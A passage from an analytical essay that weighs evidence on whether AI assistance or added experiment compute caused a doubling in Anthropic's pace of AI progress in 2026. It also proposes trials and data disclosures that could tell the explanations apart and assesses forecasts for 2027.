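Anthropic might have stopped early because compute became more expensive. Chips that researchers use for experiments are unavailable for training or for paying customers, and the first ones are probably the easiest to spare. Tadepalli allows for this and estimates that AI's part of the joint gain from labour and compute reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The market price of renting chips rose much less, about 30% in four months in early 2026, but a chip can be worth far more to Anthropic than its rental price if customers are waiting.

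Anthropic may also have been too slow to change how it used compute. Tadepalli doubts this, because AI companies constantly reconsider how they use compute. Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the ideal increase after a full year for AI to be credited with 80% of the joint gain.

AI's share of the speed-up also depends on the weight given to labour. A much higher weight would raise it, but Tadepalli finds such a weight implausible because AI companies seem to spend more on research compute than on staff. With the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI, AI would account for only 27% of the speed-up after the full increase in compute.

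Applying the split to METR's figure is also correct only if METR included the effect of added experiment compute in its 80%. If METR counted that compute among the other causes, Tadepalli has subtracted it twice. METR reported that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can add more compute, but it could also mean that many useful experiments need little of it.

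Figures for experiment compute before and after October 2025 would help a lot to settle this. METR had planned to check a different breakdown of Anthropic's compute, between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, which cannot show whether the allocation changed when progress sped up.

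### When extra compute belongs to the feedback loop

Suppose that everyone agreed on the numbers, and that AI had multiplied research labour by four and Anthropic had responded with four times the experiment compute. METR and Tadepalli could still disagree about AI's share. The formula gives the pace of software progress in four cases, relative to the old pace:

| | Old experiment compute | Four times the experiment compute |
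|---|---|---|
| Without AI's help | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| With AI's help | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Removing AI's help but keeping the extra compute lowers the pace from 4.0 to 1.9, so by this comparison AI accounts for 71% of the gain. Removing only the extra compute lowers the pace to 2.1, so compute accounts for 62%. The shares add up to 133% because labour and compute make each other more useful, so part of the gain depends on both and is counted twice. Tadepalli's shares of 55% and 45% avoid this overlap by using logarithms, which is a reasonable choice but only a convention.

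A third comparison assumes that Anthropic's managers would have allocated compute differently without AI's help. With fewer ideas to test, they would have left the extra chips with customers or training runs. The pace would then fall from 4.0 to 1.0, so AI accounts for the entire gain. In this comparison, the extra compute is part of a feedback loop in which better AI produces more ideas, managers give more compute to experiments to test them, and the experiments improve the next AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have reasoned this way.

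By contrast, chips that Anthropic ordered because of earlier sales and always meant for research would have gone to experiments anyway, so they are an outside input in every comparison. Anthropic's compute grew very quickly in 2026, so some of its experiment compute probably belongs in this group. Deciding how to count compute therefore doesn't settle how much of it moved or why.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A regulator considering a cap on experiment compute should ask what happens if AI's help stays but the extra compute goes. In this example, the cap would cut the pace of software progress almost in half. Tadepalli concludes that such limits look more useful if compute explains much of the speed-up. A forecaster who wants to know whether the loop is getting stronger should include the compute that a company moves to experiments because of AI, but only while the company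 has more to move. If experiments already use 40% of its chips, it can increase experiment compute at most 2.5-fold before it needs more chips.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra approaches the question from the other end and calculates how much AI would have to help for METR's conclusion to be true. The calculation has three steps:

1. If training compute grows as before, doubled progress requires algorithmic efficiency to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
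2. Labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding improvements. With compute on its old path, the labour uplift must be the square of the gain in efficiency growth, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Human staff grow at about the old rate, so AI's uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, it might need to be about 10.

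Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October 2026.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because different assumptions would have produced very different numbers. If the third step uses an r of 1.4, Ho and Whitfill's starting figure for computer vision, and the faster pace has lasted six months, the required uplift rises from 4 to about 9 for a doubling of efficiency growth, and from 9 to about 43 for a tripling. A poll result anywhere between 4 and 43 would have seemed to confirm the calculation.

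The poll is also poor evidence of labour uplift. METR treated it as very loose evidence. People also take on low-value tasks with AI, which can inflate their answers. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Thomas Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output that the uplift to labour from AI was only about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, and experiment compute growing as before, that uplift makes software progress 1.6 times as fast and total progress about 1.3 times as fast. AI's help with labour would then explain less than a third of a doubling in the rate of total progress. Newer models have probably raised the uplift since, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be remarkable.

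Tadepalli's argument could reconcile the figures. If Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to labour, an uplift of 2.5 to 3 is enough to double the rate of progress at first, before the easy improvements run out. A smaller speed-up would also reconcile them. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of that speed-up, Cotra's first two steps would give an uplift of about 2.7.

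Cotra's calculation is therefore most useful for checking whether estimates are consistent with each other. A doubled pace, unchanged growth in compute and an uplift of 2.5 cannot all be right if AI's help with research is the main cause. Someone who trusts Kwa's estimate has to accept that compute grew faster, that the speed-up was smaller, or that something else, such as a new training method, played a larger role.

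### Companies with similar tools

If AI helps research as much as METR believes, other developers' progress should have sped up too, since they also use AI heavily. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) makes this argument with data that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI's best public model was not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Its researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

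This result is surprising if AI speeds up research mainly by letting people test more ideas. Researchers may have designed better or larger experiments, which a count wouldn't reflect. A shortage of compute could also have held the number down, which would support Tadepalli's view that labour alone doesn't explain large gains. In either case, the number of experiments per researcher is an input to progress and doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI's models improved.

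OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase, and these data do show a sharp change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

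OpenAI had already adopted reasoning training in 2024, and the new change came in a different stage of training. It therefore looks like a second speed-up of the kind nostalgebraist argues is missing, though the measure used cannot be compared directly with the ECI.

AI need not have caused the speed-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The company could then quickly apply accumulated human discoveries and use compute it had been unable to put into pretraining. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the model from around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The ratio of seven is also large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better in pretraining than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He also mentions Toby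 Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

gw's explanation resembles nostalgebraist's, in that a delayed improvement arrives and looks like acceleration. Analysts now have such an explanation for each bend, which should make them slower to credit AI. It should also make them suspicious of explanations that they can adapt to any date after seeing the curve.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

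DeepMind's report shows that a company can hand over most of its coding to AI without a visible change in the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that the same happened at Anthropic. Anthropic's models may be more useful for research, and a small lead in capability could make a large difference if AI's help becomes important only once it can take over larger pieces of work. Each company also uses its own index, so the difference between DeepMind's steady line and the bend in Anthropic's may partly reflect different tests.

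A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the gains came very recently or AI's help replaced some other source of progress that was slowing down, in which case progress could stay steady even though AI contributed a great deal. An interview remark without figures is weaker evidence than the October report, but it still weakens that report as a counterexample.

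### Anthropic's threshold for speed and cause

The cause of a speed-up affects whether Anthropic has crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the policy, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that automated research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, accounts for the change.

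The second condition is fairly easy to meet, because it only has to be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR's 80% clearly meets it, and Tadepalli's 44% probably does too, especially since the compute in that calculation changed in response to AI. The condition would fail only if an explanation like nostalgebraist's accounted for almost all of the speed-up, and the public evidence is too weak to make AI's role implausible.

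The first condition is harder to judge from past data because METR's baseline was a relatively slow period for Anthropic. If the company's fastest sustained rate was 18 AECI points a year instead of 15, doubling it would require 36, and the observed 29 falls short. Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November, and METR considers it plausible that the company had done so by July.

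Anthropic first told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The announcement therefore commits Anthropic to a forecast that AI will double the rate of progress, but it does not establish how much of the speed-up by October 2026 was due to AI.

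## Observations and experiments that would separate the explanations

Several measurements could narrow down the cause of a speed-up like Anthropic's, and developers could make most of them with the models they already have. The most useful is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by a fixed amount. If the gain is near zero, outside inputs determine the rate of progress. If it is moderate, AI amplifies the effect of those inputs, and if it is above a certain size, the feedback loop between AI and research sustains itself.

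### How much one ECI point has to help

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated that size. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three responses:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the ECI. The returns to research, r, convert the extra effort into algorithmic efficiency. The last factor converts efficiency back into capability, since a model gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if u is at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, one extra point raises research effort by 15%, efficiency eventually rises by the same proportion, and the better algorithms add another point.

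| Input | Value used | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year | Epoch AI's 2024 study | Compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain |
| Growth of research effort | 3× a year | Staff and experiment compute each grow about 3× | Leaves out the compute that runs AI researchers |
| Returns to research (r) | 1 | Ratio of the two growth rates | Exact only in the steady state |
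| ECI points per factor of e in efficiency | 6.5 | Slope of the ECI against training compute | Assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale |

Because staff and experiment compute grow at the same rate, their relative weights don't affect the result. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic's loop would sustain itself if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

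The estimate of the actual gain compares uplift at two dates. The first is February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code, and studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the later uplift, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or a gain of about 9%.

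They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and Redwood Research also doubts it. The figure also covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, the gain in research effort falls to about 5% per point. But the 9% could also be too low, because it is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

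The threshold falls as r rises, from 19% if r is 0.8 to 11% if r is 1.4 and 8% if r is 1.9. A true gain of 9% would therefore be enough if r is 1.9. If some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, the factor of 6.5 is too high for a developer with fixed compute. A factor of 4 would raise the threshold to 25%.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a way to estimate u from a company's budget. They treat one more ECI point as equivalent to running 15–30% more AI researchers, a range based on 2023 work. If a company divides its money efficiently, the gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. A company that spent 10% of its research budget this way would gain 1.5–3% per point. A 15% gain would require spending at least half the budget on running AI researchers, and a 9% gain would require about 30–60%. No company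 has published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. Either the staff surveys overstate the gain, or the 2023 estimates understate the value of more capable models.

### What the November findings change

A feedback gain below 1 could explain the doubled pace that METR found. If outside inputs grow as before and the loop has settled, AI multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − gain). Cotra estimated that AI made software progress at Anthropic 2 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a gain between 0.5 and 0.67. The September calibration implies a gain of about 0.6. But a loop whose gain had recently risen above 1 would also pass through a doubled pace as progress accelerated, so the agreement between these estimates doesn't show that the gain is below 1.

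Staff polls provide another rough check. Reported uplift rose from about 4× in spring 2026 to about 12× in October. At METR's faster pace, models gained about 15 points in that half year. If AECI points are worth as much as ECI points, uplift rose about 8% per point, so the gain per point has not moved towards 15%. The polls are also more likely to overstate AI's help than to understate it.

The estimate of r also has to be redone, with the work of AI researchers counted as research effort. Suppose efficiency now grows three times as fast as the calibration assumed, at a continuous rate of 3.3 a year. If an analyst leaves the growth of research effort at 1.1, r comes out at 3 and the threshold falls to 5%, so the loop appears to sustain itself. This r is too high, because the work of AI researchers must have made research effort grow faster than 1.1.

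OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, a continuous growth rate of about 9 per year. The effect on research effort depends on how much of research spending goes to this compute. If the share is 1%, the compute adds only about 0.09 to the growth rate of research effort. At 30%, it would add 2.8, far more than staff and experiments together contributed in the calibration.

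### What each explanation predicts

The table compares five possible tests. The predictions for self-sustaining acceleration assume an r of 1.

| Test | Outside growth | Amplified growth | Self-sustaining acceleration | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give some research teams a model 5 ECI points better | About the same output | More output, but less than double | At least double | A developer, ideally with an outside evaluator |
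| Repeat the trial with each new model | Gain per point stays near zero | Gain stays between 0 and 15% per point | Gain passes 15% per point | The same |
| Record the order of events | Staff or compute grows faster before progress does | Uplift rises before progress, which settles at a faster pace | Uplift rises before progress, and both keep speeding up | Outsiders, if developers publish dated records |
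| Compare developers with different internal models | Pace follows each developer's staff and chips | Better internal models bring a faster but stable pace | The leader's pace keeps rising | An evaluator with access to several developers |
| Observe a slowdown in compute growth | Software progress slows | It slows by the same proportion, but more gradually | It keeps speeding up after any initial dip | Outsiders can observe it, but few could impose it |

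### A trial inside a laboratory

A developer could randomly assign research teams to its newest model or an older one, and to their usual experiment compute or four times as much. Comparing the four groups would let the developer measure how much AI and experiment compute each contribute and how far they depend on each other, which Tadepalli had to assume for Anthropic. The outcome measure should be how much compute each team's improvements save, because teams can write more code and run more experiments without producing better models.

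The trial has to measure the size of the effect accurately, since better AI would help under both amplified and self-sustaining growth. With models 5 points apart, a gain of 9% per point makes teams 1.5 times as productive, and a gain of 15% makes them twice as productive. If the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of two, telling these results apart takes about a hundred teams per group. A company could instead switch fewer teams between the models over several periods. With models 15 points apart, teams would be 3.6 or 8 times as productive, and a dozen or so teams per group would be enough. But the weaker model would be so old that the company would learn little about the gain from the next model.

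If one group uses the new model to find a better optimiser and everyone adopts it, the other group's output also rises and the measured effect shrinks. People may save suitable tasks for the periods when they have the better model, as developers did in METR's second trial. AI agents also tend to find the easy improvements first and then stall, so a trial in the weeks after a model arrives could overstate its lasting value.

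METR's pilot was a small version of such a trial. People in it worked about 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If the two models are about 10 points apart, the gain is 6% per point, which is below the threshold even before allowing for experiment compute. The gain could be quite different for open-ended research that takes months.

Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, has already urged AI companies to track the pace of software progress and to measure employees' productivity gains through surveys and randomised trials. The main obstacle to such trials is that a company in close competition would have to withhold its best tools from some of its researchers. Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations would make a trial more credible, but Anthropic would still have to agree to run it.

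### Experiments on compute and data

Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment in 2025:

- *Random compute budgets.* Give researchers different amounts of compute and compare the improvements they find. If those with little compute do nearly as well, a shortage of chips is less likely to stop the loop.
- *Scaling tests.* Take algorithms that work in small training runs and check whether they still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments.
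- *Separating data from algorithms.* Train models on older and newer data with older and newer methods. If better data explains most software progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely.

Patel and Han's later experiments on public datasets were of the third kind, but they used small models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that tests at the largest scale require as much compute as a leading training run, which only a few companies can afford. The three experiments would provide evidence on whether AI's help could keep accelerating progress if the supply of chips stopped growing, but none would show why Anthropic sped up in October 2025.

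Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to learn how easily labour replaces experiment compute. A developer could vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would show which input managers think they lack, but it could hardly measure the elasticity of substitution, because no manager can guess the effect of extra labour precisely enough. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1, and by 1.46 if it is 2. The differences are much larger after a tenfold increase, so the experiment needs a large change in labour. AI labour makes this practical, because a company can run ten times as many agents for a month but can't hire ten times as many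 people.

### Which came first

If AI caused a speed-up, researchers should have become more productive before the models began improving faster. The delay should be at least a few months, since a discovery has to go through testing and a training run before it affects a finished model.

At Anthropic, the first part of the speed-up seems to have come too early for AI to account for it. A month after METR's breakpoint, heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported an uplift of only 2×, which by Greenblatt's conversion would speed up progress by a factor of less than 1.4. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people involved.

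The large rise in reported uplift, from 4× to 12×, came later, so its main effect should appear in models that finish training in late 2026 and 2027. If the rise was real and experiment compute keeps growing normally, progress should speed up again. If progress stays at about 29 AECI points a year, either the polls overstated the uplift or harder research problems offset it.

It is hard to tell from capability scores exactly when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both probably reflect the arrival of reasoning models, yet the dates are six months apart. An error of that size could easily reverse the apparent order of uplift and progress. A company's internal records of when it discovered each improvement and how much compute each one saved would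 be much more precise.

Pretraining loss could also help, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. In December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. If Anthropic's speed-up came entirely from scaling up reasoning training, the loss should have continued on its old path through October 2025. A bend in the curve would point to better pretraining or more pretraining compute. Outsiders would need to know the compute behind each point on the curve to tell which. Even if pretraining did get better, people could have made the improvements without AI.

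### Comparing companies

Researchers at the leading companies use internal models before the public can. If AI drives progress, a company with a clearly better internal model should improve faster than expected from its staff and chips. An evaluator could measure a company's software progress in the months before and after its researchers received a much better model, and compare the change with that at other companies over the same months. The comparison would remove the effect of any discovery that reached the whole industry at once.

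Several things weaken the comparison. A company that is behind can copy known methods, so it may improve quickly even with weaker AI. Once a developer releases its model, competitors' researchers can use it too. The companies also measure progress with different internal indices, which makes it hard to interpret cases like Google DeepMind's steady trend. A common set of private benchmarks would solve that problem, but there would still be only three or four companies at the frontier, so one unusual training run could determine the result.

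### When compute growth slows

A slowdown in compute growth would test AI-driven acceleration across a whole company and over a longer period than any trial. Smaller training runs would reduce capability growth under every explanation, so analysts would first have to subtract that direct effect.

The remaining slowdown could still be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With both at 10, capability is 100, and it stays at 100 if AI raises efficiency to 1,000 while compute remains at 10. Progress would appear to depend entirely on chips, even though AI had found algorithms a hundred times as good, because those algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. A long compute shortage might also lead researchers to look for methods that work well in small runs,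 as academic laboratories do now. The shortage would then slow progress less than past dependence on compute suggests.

Slow AI progress could itself slow compute growth, because a company whose models disappoint customers may have less money for chips. A delay with an unrelated cause is therefore better evidence. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An analyst could compare developers that lost planned capacity this way with similar ones that didn't. But a cancelled site doesn't affect compute until it would have opened, often about two years later. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues used to forecast delays, don't show an industry-wide slowdown until about 2028.

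### What developers could publish

Much of the missing evidence consists of ordinary company records. Cunningham and colleagues single out three gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending divides among its inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to technical advances. Their full list is longer, and the most relevant items are:

| Data | What it would help to establish |
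|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024, including compute used after pretraining | How much progress came from better software, and whether a shift to reinforcement learning explains it |
| Research staff by seniority and role | Whether hiring explains a speed-up |
| Experiment compute by field and year | Whether researchers had more chips for testing ideas |
| Compute used to run AI for research, by field and year | How large AI's part in research effort is |
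| Total research spending, adjusted for changing prices | How fast research effort grew |
| Efficiency gains at several training scales | How much progress depends on larger training runs |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | How much one ECI point adds to research |
| Performance of people, AI and mixed teams on real training problems | Which research still depends on people |
| Spending on data | How much of the progress better data explains |

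For Anthropic's speed-up, the figures for experiment compute matter most, since METR has already examined training compute and staff numbers. Figures for the compute that runs AI researchers come next, because almost no public data on it exist. Companies could publish both as indices, with the first year set to 100, to avoid disclosing their total compute. They would also have to give the shares, or the figures would have the same weakness as OpenAI's 100-fold increase.

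In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of the share of its AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It said that evaluators from several outside organisations would monitor these measurements. The headline result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

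The 26% figure is relevant, but it differs from the automation share α, which measures how much research effort responds to more AI work. Claude might lead the quarter of the work that is easiest to delegate, while people decide how fast the rest proceeds. If the figure did equal α, an r of 1.4 would give a feedback gain of 0.36. Repeated measurements would be more useful, especially if they separated routine engineering from the choice of experiments. Anthropic has compared Claude with its researchers on choosing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

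The oversight measure provides little evidence about the cause of a speed-up, though it is relevant to the risks. Compute allocation provides more direct evidence about the cause, but only if it is tracked over time and compute for experiments is separated from compute for training and for running AI researchers. Anthropic expects all three measurements to shift if companies agree to slow AI development, so later changes could reflect policy as well as technology.

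### Forecasts for 2027

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but it clearly predicts that the pace of progress will keep rising.

The next table projects Anthropic's best AECI score forward from Model 4's 178.6 in October 2026 under three assumptions. The last assumption is much milder than Cotra's extrapolation.

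| Pace after October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to 15 points a year | 186 | 194 |
| Stays at 29 points a year | 193 | 208 |
| Rises steadily from 29 to 58 points a year | 196 | 220 |

METR's predictions for held-back models were off by 2 to 4 points. Scores in April 2027 could therefore show a return to the old pace, but probably not whether the pace is still rising. By October the gap between the last two rows would be about 13 points. If inputs had kept growing as before, a score near 208 would be strong evidence against compounding. A score near 220 would support compounding only if growth in training and experiment compute had not also sped up. An apparent slowdown would be weak evidence if the benchmarks had become too easy by then.

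The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, starts from METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the doubling in the pace of progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). On that estimate, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. That puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the group's scenario. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, previously gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

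A company could test the forecast directly by giving the same research goal and experiment compute to a group of AI agents and to a group of its best people working without AI. If the people still do clearly better at the end of 2027, the forecast has failed. Anthropic's measure of AI-led research would give earlier but weaker evidence. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. If the AI-led share is still near 26% next summer, that would be evidence against the forecast. A deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested, because it assumes there won't be one.

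Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. If this doesn't happen, it would hardly refute their forecast, since they consider failure about as likely as success. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI researchers can't easily collect. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's conclusions but became less comfortable with them, partly because experiment compute probably drove some of the acceleration.

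If companies automate AI research in 2027 but their models still trail experts in fields with little good training data, Lifland and colleagues will have forecast the feedback loop correctly but been wrong about how far its effects spread. If progress slows when experiment compute stops growing quickly, even though researchers have better models than before, both Cotra and Lifland and colleagues will have overestimated the feedback loop.
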